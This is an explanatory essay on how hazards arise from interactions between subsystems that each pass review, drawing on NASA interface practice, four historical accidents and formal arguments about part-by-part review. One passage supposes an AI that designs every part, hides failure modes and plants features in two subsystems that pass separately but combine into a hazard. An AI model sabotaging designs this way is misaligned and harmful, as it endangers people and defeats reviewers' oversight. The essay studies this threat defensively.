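# Sabotage Spread Across Subsystem Interfaces: What Part-by-Part Review Can Detect

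## How complex designs are divided up for review

Engineers design a power plant, an aircraft or a computer chip in parts, because no one person or team can master all of it, and they review it in parts too. Each team shows that its own part does what it should and fits the parts next to it, and those separate judgements make up much of the case for accepting the whole. Such a review can miss a flaw that isn't contained in any single part. The flaw may be an accident, or it may be sabotage by a designer who gives two or more parts features that look acceptable separately but are dangerous together.

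### From the whole to the parts

A subsystem is a part of a design with its own requirements, responsible team and review. A plant's subsystems include its cooling circuit and control system, while a chip's include its processor cores, memory and power supply network. The boundaries between subsystems follow engineering disciplines, since people who understand pumps rarely write control software, but they also follow contracts. According to *Interface Management*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, a project's organisation and contractor arrangements help decide where the boundaries fall. A design may therefore be divided between teams in different cities at a point where its physics alone would not require a boundary.

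NASA publishes its procedures in full, which makes them a convenient example. Other industries have rules and names of their own.

Under NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's rules for systems engineering, a project turns each expectation of its customers and users into a measurable "shall" statement. The technical team then breaks those statements down by function, time and behaviour, and derives requirements for the next level of the design. It repeats this at each level until it reaches things that a team can build, buy or reuse. Engineers call this requirement flow-down. For example, a requirement that a vehicle's electronics stay below some temperature might become, one level down, a flow rate for the cooling loop and a limit on the heat that each cabinet gives off. The cabinet's designers work to that heat limit. Their specification, the set of measurable requirements that the part must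 meet, need not mention the vehicle, although NASA does require each requirement to be traceable up to its parent and down to its children.

Some properties, such as mass and power, can be divided by giving every subsystem a share, with the shares adding up to the total. NASA has its projects track the remaining margin of both. Safety cannot be divided this way, because parts that each meet their specification can still interact dangerously.

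### Interfaces and the documents that control them

An interface is a boundary across which two subsystems affect each other, through signals, forces, heat, current, timing or shared resources. The parts need not touch. *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control* (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, 1997), a guide for NASA's engineers, gives the example of noise that travels from one component through the structure to another. Slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) distinguish what crosses the boundary (current, data, strain, fluid, heat) from the medium that carries it, such as a bolt, a wire, a pipe or the environment.

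Lalli and colleagues recommend finding the interfaces with an N-squared diagram, a grid with a cell for every pair of items in the design. N items make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so their sample diagram for an orbiting spacecraft, with twelve items from fuel pods to gyroscopes, has 66 pairs. Engineers mark each cell with the kind of interface they find there, or leave it blank.

The two sides record their agreement in an interface control document (ICD), which lists what crosses the interface and the limits on it. Lalli and colleagues sort the contents of ICDs into four kinds.

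- Electrical and functional: the shape and voltage of signals, data format and coding, update timing, cables, shielding and grounding, protective devices.
- Mechanical and physical: dimensions and tolerances, mass and centre of gravity, the loads a part can carry, stiffness, thermal expansion, corrosion between materials in contact.
- Software: message structure, communication protocol, the order and timing of events, detection of errors and recovery from them.
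- Supplied services: electrical power, with its voltage, frequency and permitted interruptions; fluids, with their pressure, temperature, flow and purity; communications; the surrounding air.

One of their sample entries, condensed from the documents of a submarine weapons programme, covers the cooling water for three cabinets of navigation instruments. These are its main terms.

| Item | Agreed limit |
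|---|---|
| Water temperature at the inlet | 48 to 54 °F |
| Temperature alarms | 47 °F falling and 56 °F rising, each ±1 °F |
| Working pressure (gauge) | 57 to 85 psi |
| Flow to each cabinet | 2.0 gallons a minute, ±10% |
| Heat the water must remove, all three cabinets | at least 2.25 kW |
| Change in water temperature | at most 6 °F, no faster than 0.25 °F a second, no more than once in 30 minutes |

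With these numbers, the cabinet designers can ignore the pumps, and the pump designers can ignore the gyroscopes. Other entries specify timing. For example, for a satellite on a Titan IV/Centaur rocket, the signal that arms a safety relay for the satellite's main engines must come 10 seconds after the second main engine cutoff and last 3 seconds, each to within half a second.

Lalli and colleagues expect an ICD to contain about 80 percent of its detail at the preliminary design review, when the team has a first solution to present, and 99 percent near the critical design review, when the detailed design is ready. Each gap is listed as a "void" with an owner, a due date and, where possible, provisional bounds. In their telemetry example, the minimum height of one pulse is provisionally set at 9 volts, plus or minus 2, and the guidance engineers must supply the final figure within 45 days after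 their preliminary review. The owners of both sides of the interface sign the document, and neither may change the agreed design without the other's consent.

The ICD also needs a custodian, and Lalli and colleagues want that person to be outside the design teams, because designers dislike freezing a design and tend to disclose only the minimum they think necessary. The custodian should read each entry as a stranger would who had to build the other side from it. An engineer should be able to judge from the ICD alone whether the two sides are compatible, even at the worst extremes of their tolerances. The internal workings of the parts are deliberately left out, which keeps the document short but also limits what a reviewer can learn from it.

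### What happens at a design review

NASA defines a technical review as an evaluation of a project, or an element of it, by the technical team and other knowledgeable people. They assess progress, look for weak or marginal design, and judge whether the work is ready for its next stage. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, reviews under *GSFC-STD-1001A* range in scope from a single subsystem to the entire mission.

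Reviews are scheduled mainly by how mature the design is, and secondarily by the calendar. An early review settles the requirements, and another settles the architecture and how requirements are allocated to the next level down. At the preliminary design review, the team presents its first design solution, with plans for integrating and checking it. The critical design review fixes the detailed design. Later reviews cover integration, operation and flight.

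The review of a single subsystem consists largely of comparisons. The team presents the requirements, the design, and evidence that the design meets the requirements, which may come from analysis, measurement and inspection, demonstration or functional tests. Reviewers also check the drawings against the ICDs. To help them, Lalli and colleagues advise designers to bracket every feature on a drawing that would affect an interface if changed. Reviewers file each objection as a discrepancy or a request for action. Under NASA's rules, the review closes only when the people responsible, including an engineering authority not funded by the project, agree on what to do about each item. A senior official then signs a memo stating that the review succeeded.

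### Reviewing parts and reviewing the whole

Most of this review is verification, which checks that a product conforms to its requirements. Validation is a further check that the product serves its intended use in its intended surroundings. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) summarizes the difference as whether engineers built the system correctly versus whether they built the right system.

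A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a tank under too much pressure with people nearby. It depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so a subsystem's specification may not mention it. In the kind of safety assessment the National Academies describe, engineers list the system's hazards, rank the risks, choose safeguards and write safety requirements, which they pass down to the subsystems along with the other requirements. If they leave a hazard off the list because nobody thought of it, there will be no requirement for it that anyone can verify.

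In the cooling water example, a reviewer of that subsystem checks that the water arrives between 48 and 54 °F. A reviewer of the whole vessel has to work out what happens when the crew switch pumps while another user of the same loop draws its maximum, and whether any such combination causes harm. The whole-vessel review has no natural end, because the combinations are not listed anywhere.

In strict part-by-part review, reviewers approve each subsystem based on its own evidence and its interface control documents (ICDs), and nobody separately judges the whole. NASA, by contrast, requires validation as well as verification, and it reviews the complete mission. But evidence about the assembled system comes late. The first verification and validation results are due at the system integration review, after the detailed design has passed. Whoever reviews the whole also starts from parts that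 other people have already accepted.

One AI system might design every part and also write the interface control documents (ICDs), and it may have aims that its users do not share. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) lists as a risk a mismatch between the objectives as the AI interprets them and what people intended, and allows that the system itself could conceal failure modes. Such a designer could place features in two subsystems that meet their specifications and agree with the ICD, but together produce a hazard under some combination of operating conditions. When two human teams negotiate an interface, they check each other's numbers because each will suffer if the other's are wrong. That check is lost when one designer works on both sides, and an outside custodian of the interface has only the designer's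 own documents to read. Reviewers then have to find a danger that none of the part-level requirements describes, in a set of parts that all pass.

### How far AI has entered engineering design

Engineers already use AI widely, mostly as an assistant. According to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), 71 percent of surveyed engineers say that AI saves time, but only 9 percent believe that it improves accuracy. The survey also found that 52 percent check AI output with a quick manual calculation. This check is sensible for a beam or a flow rate, but it will reveal little about how two subsystems behave together.

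Construction is adopting AI more slowly. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported on a global survey of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals by Bluebeam, a software firm. It found that 27 percent use AI in their operations and 52 percent still use paper in the design phase. The gap between 86 and 27 percent reflects different industries and probably different questions, since trying a chatbot is easier than using AI in a firm's operations.

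AI adoption is further along in simulation. SimScale's *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026) reports that adoption in engineering and simulation workflows doubled in less than a year, and that 92 percent of organisations use surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations. McKinsey's *On the brink of a revolution?* describes a 2023 survey in which two-thirds of respondents had used AI or machine learning in simulation, but only 5 percent had done so at scale. SimScale sells simulation software and surveyed engineering leaders (350 of them, according to BriefGlance's *Engineering AI Unlocks 4x More Design Options, Reshaping Innovation* (2026)), so its numbers may be somewhat inflated. Surrogate models also only predict how a design will behave, and someone else still chooses the design. SimScale itself describes AI copilots as mainstream but fully autonomous agents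 as at an early stage. By the end of 2025, most vendors of design and simulation software had added an AI assistant or chatbot, according to the trade magazine Digital Engineering (2025).

Demonstrations go further than practice, and they usually involve agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. Massoudi and Fuge, cited in *DUCTILE* (2026), showed that agents can support requirements analysis, functional decomposition and architecture trade-offs, the tasks involved in dividing a system into parts. The agent in *RocketAgent* (2026) designs thrust chambers for liquid-fuel rockets, a job that spans several disciplines. *RocketAgent* also describes earlier work in which Chen and Bao used specialised agents to design reinforced-concrete beams that comply with building codes. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) cites ChatEDA, which automates the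 chip design workflow from end to end.

*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark from September 2026, gives a less favourable assessment. It tested frontier agents in professional industrial design software, on tasks that included optimisation under constraints and coordination of several programs, and concluded that a "profound gap" separates general intelligence from the demands of professional engineering. It also warns that an engineering model can look correct and still be unusable because of faults in its geometry, so a plausible picture at the end of a demonstration is weak evidence that the model is usable.

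A beam or a thrust chamber is a single component that its designer can test against known physics. Designing every subsystem in a plant and writing the ICDs is a much larger job, and neither the surveys nor these demonstrations show that anyone has given it to an AI system. In 2025, Göpfert and colleagues called highly autonomous design the "more extreme and distant case", though they had no doubt that design was heading that way. By their count, the number of papers published each year on AI and engineering rose sevenfold between about 2017 and 2024.

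## Hazards that arise when no part has failed

An accident can happen even when every part meets its requirements, because the parts can interact in a harmful way. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who works on software and safety, calls this a component interaction accident. She distinguishes it from a component failure accident, in which a part breaks, such as a valve that sticks or a weld that cracks. Engineers usually look for a broken part when they investigate an accident, and the remedy is a stronger part or a spare.

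Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, describe a case in which Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. As a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target. The weapons software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile when the chosen one was in a poor position, so it fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody had known that it would. The pilot had followed his orders and the software had worked as designed, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing.

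### What the separate study of parts assumes

Engineers can add up the mass of a design part by part, but not its safety. Leveson and Thomas list four conditions that must hold before separate analyses combine into a correct account of the whole:

- Each component operates independently.
- A component acts the same when examined alone as it does in the system.
- Components are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
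- Engineers can examine the interactions in pairs and then combine the results.

Independence matters most when engineers multiply probabilities. Suppose a battery fails on one flight in 1,000, and the system that clears smoke from the cabin also fails on one flight in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide on one flight in a million. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If the battery's failure also cuts the power to the smoke system, P(B given A) is 1, and the two failures coincide on one flight in 1,000. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with this weakness. The manufacturer of its lithium-ion batteries had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered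 their control system.

A part can also behave differently in new surroundings. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. This worked as intended on land, but every car parked on a moving ferry moves with its engine off. The device disabled the rental cars aboard, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

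Feedback makes a part's behaviour depend on how other parts respond to it. The certified rudder pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, and the pilot feels this and eases off the brake. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots pressed harder and for longer. An engineer who examined only the pedals would have missed this and ordered stronger ones.

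Interactions in pairs are the easiest to study, but a hazard may need three conditions at once. A power supply that can deliver 10 amperes can safely run any two devices that draw 4 amperes each, but a third raises the total to 12 and overloads it. If the danger grows with a product such as x₁x₂x₃, any test that holds one of the variables at zero will show no danger. The twelve-item spacecraft diagram described earlier has 66 pairs, 220 groups of three, and 4,083 groups of two or more in all, and nobody reviews every group.

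A 2012 landing in Moscow is an example. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, therefore stayed locked. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment. High power would have been the right response if the reversers had been open, and the locked reversers would not have accelerated the aircraft without it.

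Leveson and Thomas accept that the four conditions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, and they attribute most of the complexity added since then to software. This seems to overstate slightly how well the conditions held for older systems, since one of the four accidents below involved steel rods and beams, and another, in 1960, involved an electrical relay.

### Timing: Mars Polar Lander

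NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned its antenna away from Earth on 3 December 1999, as planned, entered the Martian atmosphere minutes later, and never made contact again. To save money, the project had chosen not to transmit data during the descent, so the investigators had to work from the design and from tests on similar hardware. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as a premature shutdown of the descent engines. The board that the laboratory appointed to write the report had little doubt about this, though it could not rule out other causes.

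The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. JPL describes how this could go wrong:

1. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hangs from its parachute, the legs unfold. The movement makes a sensor signal contact for a moment.
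2. If the false signal lasts for two readings, the software records a touchdown for that leg. The engines are not affected yet, because the software cannot shut them down above 40 metres.
3. The leg settles and the sensor correctly reads "no contact", but the software keeps its earlier record.
4. About a minute later, the radar detects an altitude of 40 metres. The software checks for sensors that are stuck on, finds none, and marks them all as healthy.
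5. The software now has a recorded touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act. It stops the engines, and the lander falls and hits the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, it depends on when the readings fall. Tests on the lander's own legs and on a development model gave average durations from 5 to 33 milliseconds. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the next Mars lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. JPL concluded that the signals in either test would have caused an engine shutdown.

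A reviewer of the legs and sensors would have seen that they detected contact reliably and gave a brief false signal at a height where it seemed harmless. The software's reviewer would have found that the code matched its written requirements and correctly ignored a sensor that was stuck on. The false signal was dangerous because it came while the software was already recording, which a reviewer could see only by comparing the timelines of the sensors and the software.

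Leveson and Thomas say that the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor. But JPL's documents show that the early start was a system-level requirement, which came from trouble with processor load on earlier missions. The same requirement also forbade any use of the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later raised to 40. The project left out this prohibition when it carried over the rest of the requirement into the software specification.

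The software therefore did not meet the system requirements, yet it passed against its own specification. That specification omitted the relevant sentence from the system requirements, so no test checked it. The sentence was also weak, because it was meant to guard against false signals but never mentioned them. One added line of code, which clears the record before each new reading, fixed the problem for the next lander.

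Some engineers knew about the false signal. It showed up in a leg test on 16 June 1997, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent when programmers and reviewers went through the code two weeks later. In June 1998, engineers tested the whole spacecraft, unfolding the legs with the touchdown software running. The sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the test did not reveal the false signal. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again.

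NASA had one more chance to catch the flaw after it lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. A team of more than 50 senior JPL experts listed ways in which the lander could fail, and JPL reports that the list included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing, and the experts were satisfied. They had identified the right hazard for the whole system but dismissed it on evidence about the software alone. A test engineer working on the next lander found the flaw only after the first lander was lost. The engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines still shut down later.

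### Load path: the Hyatt Regency walkways

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City had three walkways suspended across its atrium, with the second-floor walkway hanging directly beneath the fourth-floor one. These two fell on 17 July 1981. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports 113 dead and 186 injured. The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* gives a later toll of 114 dead and more than 200 injured.

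Each walkway rested on steel box beams. In the approved plans, continuous rods hung from the roof framing and passed through the fourth-floor beams and then the second-floor beams, with a nut and washer on the rod supporting each beam from below. If each walkway puts a load P on a rod, the upper part of the rod carries 2P, but the connection at the fourth-floor beam carries only P because the nut there supports only that beam. Two people hanging from the same rope, one above the other, load it in the same way: each needs to grip only hard enough to support themselves.

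During construction, the steel fabricator drew two sets of rods to hang the walkways instead of one. The first ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beams, and the second ran from those beams down to the second-floor beams. The connection between the fourth-floor beam and the upper rod therefore had to carry both walkways, twice the load it would have carried with a single set of rods.

Other loads barely changed. The roof still supported 2P at each rod, the upper rod still carried 2P, and the second-floor connection still carried P. A reviewer of the roof framing or the lower walkway would have found the same figures as before. A reviewer of the fourth-floor walkway alone would have seen the same beams and the same people to support. An engineer had to follow the lower walkway's load up to the roof to see that it now passed through the upper walkway's beams. Stamps on the fabricator's drawings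 indicate that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all reviewed them.

In this case one part was clearly deficient by itself. The National Bureau of Standards calculated that even with continuous rods, the connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength expected under the city's building code. An engineer who checked that joint against the code would have rejected it with or without the change. With the change, the walkways could hold little more than their own weight. The investigators estimated from a videotape made minutes before the collapse that 63 people were on the two walkways, a load far below what the code required them to support.

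According to the investigators, the original arrangement would have carried that crowd despite its inadequate connection. The third-floor walkway offers some support for this, since it had the same type of connection but no other walkway hanging from it, and it stayed up. By Leveson's definition, the collapse was partly a component failure, because a connection broke under a load it should have withstood. The rest of the cause was the interaction, which doubled the load on the structure's weakest point.

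### Grounding: Mercury-Redstone 1

On 21 November 1960 NASA tried to launch an uncrewed Mercury capsule on a Redstone rocket, the first attempt to fly the two together. *MR-1*, from NASA's history of the Mercury programme, reports that the engine ignited on schedule but stopped after the rocket had risen four or five inches, and the rocket settled back on its fins. The escape rocket, which was meant to pull the capsule clear in an emergency, then rose 4,000 feet without it. After that the parachutes came out and hung beside the fuelled rocket, whose self-destruct system was still armed.

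A two-pronged plug in the rocket's tail connected it to equipment on the ground. As the rocket rose, one prong separated about half an inch before the other. During that interval, if the rocket had no connection to electrical ground, current could close a relay that sent the normal signal to cut off the engine. On this flight the interval lasted 21 milliseconds, just long enough for the relay to close.

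The capsule's electronics received the signal that normally comes at the end of powered flight and correctly discarded the escape rocket, which a capsule no longer needs at that point. Engineers were pleased that the capsule's sequence system had worked perfectly.

Earlier Redstones had used similar circuits without trouble. Time magazine reported NASA's explanation that this was the first such delay in 60 Redstone firings. According to George Low, a NASA official who reported on the investigation, the likely reason was that the Mercury version had a longer tank and weighed more, so it rose more slowly. It therefore took longer to travel the half inch between the first prong's disconnection and the second's, and the delay became dangerous.

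A reviewer of the plug would have found both prongs making good contact. A reviewer of the relay circuit would have found it working normally during checkout, because the rocket was grounded whenever anyone tested it on the pad. The faulty behaviour required the rocket to be ungrounded with one prong out, which happened only during launch. Engineers later developed sneak circuit analysis to search for unintended electrical paths of this kind.

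None of the parts broke a written rule, as far as Low's memos show. One could still fault the circuit, since its safety depended on how quickly two prongs separated and apparently nobody had made that interval a requirement. Low first reported the explanation two days after the attempt, when engineers at Cape Canaveral had proposed it but their colleagues in Huntsville had not yet confirmed it. The engineers changed the connections by adding a ground cable long enough to stay attached until every plug was out, and by altering the circuit so that a cutoff signal could not reach the capsule during the first 130 seconds of thrust. A second attempt on 19 December, with both changes in place, succeeded.

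### Software and hardware: Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew on 4 June 1996. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), states that the rocket behaved normally for 36 seconds, until both of its inertial reference systems failed. These units measure the rocket's motion and report it to the main flight computer. Ariane 5 carried two so that one could take over if the other failed.

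Much of the software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units came from the older Ariane 4. It included an alignment function that prepares the unit before launch and has no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it keep running for about 40 seconds after liftoff because this made it easier to restart a countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 inherited that setting but did not need it.

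While it ran, the function converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value never reached that limit during those seconds. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and gained horizontal speed much faster, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed. The program did not handle the error at that point, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required.

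The backup unit ran the same software and measured the same motion, so it had already shut down for the same reason. A spare protects against random breakdowns, which seldom affect two units at once, but a mistake in shared software affects both. The flight computer then interpreted a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air broke it apart.

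A reviewer of the inertial units would have seen equipment with a good record on Ariane 4, plus a backup, and a reviewer of the new trajectory would have seen a path the rocket could fly. The overflow occurred only when the software ran on that trajectory, and nobody had tested the two together. The specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so checking the units against it could not have revealed the mismatch.

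Writers disagree about which part was to blame. SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* names the overflow in its title, while BTW Media, retelling the Board's report, treats it as the trigger and looks to earlier decisions about the reused function and its testing for the explanation. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) contrasts the Board's emphasis on poor software practice with a systems engineering view. Both views are reasonable. A software reviewer could have found the unprotected conversion by reading the code, but the same conversion was safe on Ariane 4 and became dangerous on Ariane 5 even though nobody had changed the code.

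### Whether some part was at fault after all

A critic of Leveson's distinction could point out that in most of these accidents, one part had a faulty requirement or an inadequate design. The lander's software specification was missing a sentence, the hotel's connection violated the building code, and the specification for Ariane's inertial units didn't include the new trajectory. Better review of individual parts might have prevented all three losses. Attributing an accident to interactions can also excuse a careless designer too easily, by spreading the blame over the whole system.

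Much of this disagreement is about the word "failure". Leveson and Thomas say a part has failed when it does not meet its requirements, and they include mistakes in software requirements among the causes that studying parts separately misses. Someone who blames a faulty requirement is often describing the same event as someone who says that no part failed. After any accident, someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it and then say that some part lacked it. For Mercury-Redstone 1, the requirement would be that the relay must not close when the prongs separate 21 milliseconds apart on an ungrounded rocket. It is hard to see how a reviewer of the relay would have thought of this beforehand.

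A more useful test is to ask what a competent reviewer could have objected to with only the documents for one part. At the hotel, the building code and a calculation of the connection's strength were enough to justify an objection. For Ariane, a reviewer could have questioned the function that kept running with no purpose, or the unprotected conversion, but would have needed the trajectory to know that these would destroy the rocket. For Mars Polar Lander, JPL thought it was possible, though difficult, to find the error by reading the code. The reviewer would have had to ask why the software kept a touchdown record after the sensor had stopped signalling contact, and what could have caused the signal so early. The answer to the second question was in the leg test results.

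## What makes a flaw distributed

After an accident, investigators can ask what a competent reviewer of each part would have objected to. Reviewers who want to find a flaw beforehand need a definition that they can apply to a design on paper. A distributed flaw is a set of features in two or more subsystems that meets three conditions:

1. Each feature is acceptable in its own part, meaning that a competent reviewer with only that part's documents and its ICDs would pass it.
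2. Together, the features create a hazard.
3. Each feature is necessary to the hazard. Engineers could remove the hazard by giving any one of these parts a different acceptable feature and leaving the rest of the design alone.

The third condition prevents the colour of the cabinets from counting as part of the flaw. It also excludes any hazard that one part creates by itself, regardless of the other parts.

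The failed Mercury-Redstone launch fits the definition. The plug and the relay were each acceptable on their own, and the engine would have kept running if the plug's prongs had separated at the same time or if the relay had been slower to close.

Nobody intended that flaw, and the definition does not depend on intent. *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* (Kaloudi and Li, 2021) treats unintentional risks that emerge from interactions as a matter of safety and intentional ones as a matter of security. Intent affects how likely a dangerous combination is, but not how dangerous it is.

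### Switching features on and off

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for flaws of this kind in the harnesses of AI agents. A harness is the software that gives a language model memory, instructions and tools, and some harnesses update themselves as the agent works. In one example, an update to the instructions adds a user named Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts, and an update to the memory stores a bank account. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

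For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three cases, could still do its task with either update alone, and broke a safety rule with both. On the banking tasks of one benchmark, 22 of 157 eligible pairs failed. On two other benchmarks, the figures were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243. The benchmarks' tasks differ too much to infer a general rate from these numbers. Nobody planted the failures, and the updates came from ordinary methods for improving agents.

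Zhang and colleagues also tested updates in groups of three, which takes eight configurations per group. They found 15 failures among 138 eligible triples on the banking tasks and 3 among 578 on another benchmark. In all 18 cases, each update alone and every pair was safe, so testing all the pairs would not have revealed the failures.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal formal version. One agent has capability u₁ and another has u₂. Neither can reach a forbidden goal alone, but anyone with both capabilities can. Spera calls the smallest groups of capabilities that lead to a forbidden goal "minimal unsafe sets", a concept close to the third condition above. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on methods for such checks. Spera claims the first formal proof of the result for AI agents, but acknowledges that security researchers have for decades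 studied attackers who combine permissions.

### Why separate approvals fit some designs badly

Part-by-part review has a limit that does not depend on how careful the reviewers are. Take a system with two parts, a controller and a valve. Let A be the set of controllers that reviewers accept, B the set of valves they accept, and S the set of controller-valve pairs that are safe together.

1. Reviewers judge each part without regard to which version of the other it will meet. Any controller in A may therefore end up with any valve in B, and the designs that pass are all the pairs (a, b) with a from A and b from B. Mathematicians call this set the product A × B.
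2. The review is sound if every design that passes is safe, which means that every pair in A × B is also in S.
3. The review rejects no safe design if every pair in S is also in A × B.
4. A review can therefore do both only if S = A × B.

Reviewers who check controllers and valves separately can accept every safe design and reject every unsafe one only if the safe set is a product, meaning that it consists of every pairing of a controller from one list with a valve from another. Better reviewers can draw up better lists, but the designs they approve will still form a product. The same argument applies to any number of parts.

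Engineers can check for this by swapping parts. If S is a product and (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both safe, then (a, b′) and (a′, b) must also be safe. If either swapped design is unsafe, S is not a product.

### Two delays

Suppose the controller takes between 0 and 1 second to react to rising pressure in a vessel, and the valve takes between 0 and 1 second to open. The vessel is safe if the two delays add up to at most 1.2 seconds. A design with a controller delay of 0.9 seconds and a valve delay of 0.2 is therefore safe, and so is one with a controller delay of 0.2 and a valve delay of 0.9. If the two designs swap valves, the first has a total delay of 1.8 seconds and is unsafe, so the safe set is not a product of a set of controller delays and a set of valve delays.

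If each part's specification allows a delay of up to 1 second, every combination passes. The combinations fill a square with sides of length 1, and the unsafe ones fill a triangle in one corner with two sides of length 0.8. The triangle's area is 0.8 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.32, so 32 percent of combinations are unsafe if the delays are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

A limit of 0.6 seconds on each part removes the hazard, because the sum can no longer exceed 1.2. But it accepts only 36 percent of combinations (0.6 × 0.6) when 68 percent are safe, so it rejects about 47 percent of the safe ones. Uneven limits reject even more, because limits of x and y rule out every unsafe combination only if x + y is at most 1.2, and the accepted area xy is then largest when x and y are equal. Looser limits reject fewer safe combinations but let some unsafe ones through.

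| Limit on each delay | Combinations accepted | Unsafe, of those accepted | Discarded, of those safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.8 s | 64% | 12.5% | 18% |
| 0.7 s | 49% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.6 s | 36% | 0% | 47% |

The controller team could instead finish first and tell the valve team how much time is left. This would not rule out any safe designs, but the valve's limit would depend on the controller, and the valve team would have to wait. Formal contracts between parts make this kind of dependence explicit.

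Car designers have measured how many good designs are excluded when each parameter has its own limits. *Computing solution spaces for robust design* (Zimmermann and von Hoessle, 2013) describes a region of good designs with a permitted interval for each design parameter. Together, the intervals form a box, which is a product set. *On the Optimal Decomposition of High-Dimensional Solution Spaces of Complex Systems* (Erschen et al., 2018) reports that such boxes typically capture only a small portion of the good designs.

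In *A Sampling-Based Optimization Algorithm for Solution Spaces with Pair-Wise Coupled Design Variables*, Harbrecht, Tröndle and Zimmermann give figures for a chassis with six variables: the characteristics of the dampers, springs and anti-roll bars, each at the front and rear. Their box had a volume of 0.0035. When the front and rear settings of each component could depend on each other, the largest region had a volume of 0.025, about seven times as much.

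They then used a statistical analysis of good designs to choose the pairs. The two dampers stayed together, but each spring was paired with the anti-roll bar on the same axle. With the same search method, the average region more than doubled in size. The strongest interactions here were between different components on the same axle, so dividing the work by component type, as engineering disciplines tend to do, would separate features that most need joint review.

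### Settings that must not match

In the delay example, a shorter delay is always safer, so a reviewer of the controller learns something from its delay. A controller that takes 0.9 seconds has a 70 percent chance of being paired with a valve that makes the vessel unsafe, while one that takes 0.2 seconds has no chance of this. The reviewer can at least ask for a faster controller.

That is impossible when the harm depends on whether two settings match. Suppose each part has a setting from 1 to 1,000, and the system is unsafe exactly when the settings are equal. Two machines on one floor might behave like this if their vibrations build up only when they run at the same speed, so that no speed is dangerous for either machine by itself.

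Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct software agents that work this way in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. One agent sends a number, and the other runs a dangerous program only if that number equals its own. They prove that no list of approved agents picks out exactly the safe pairs by swapping the two agents' numbers. The pair (1, 2) is safe, so reviewers who reject no safe design must accept 1 in the first agent and 2 in the second. The pair (2, 1) is also safe, so they must accept 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The reviewers have then accepted 1 in both agents, which allows the unsafe pair (1, 1).

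Any rule that allows the same setting in both parts admits the hazard. A sound rule must therefore divide the settings between the parts, and the best division reserves 500 for each. This rule accepts 500 × 500 = 250,000 of the 999,000 safe combinations, about a quarter, to prevent a hazard that affects one combination in 1,000. With a million settings, the hazard is a thousand times rarer, but the best sound rule still accepts only about a quarter of the safe combinations.

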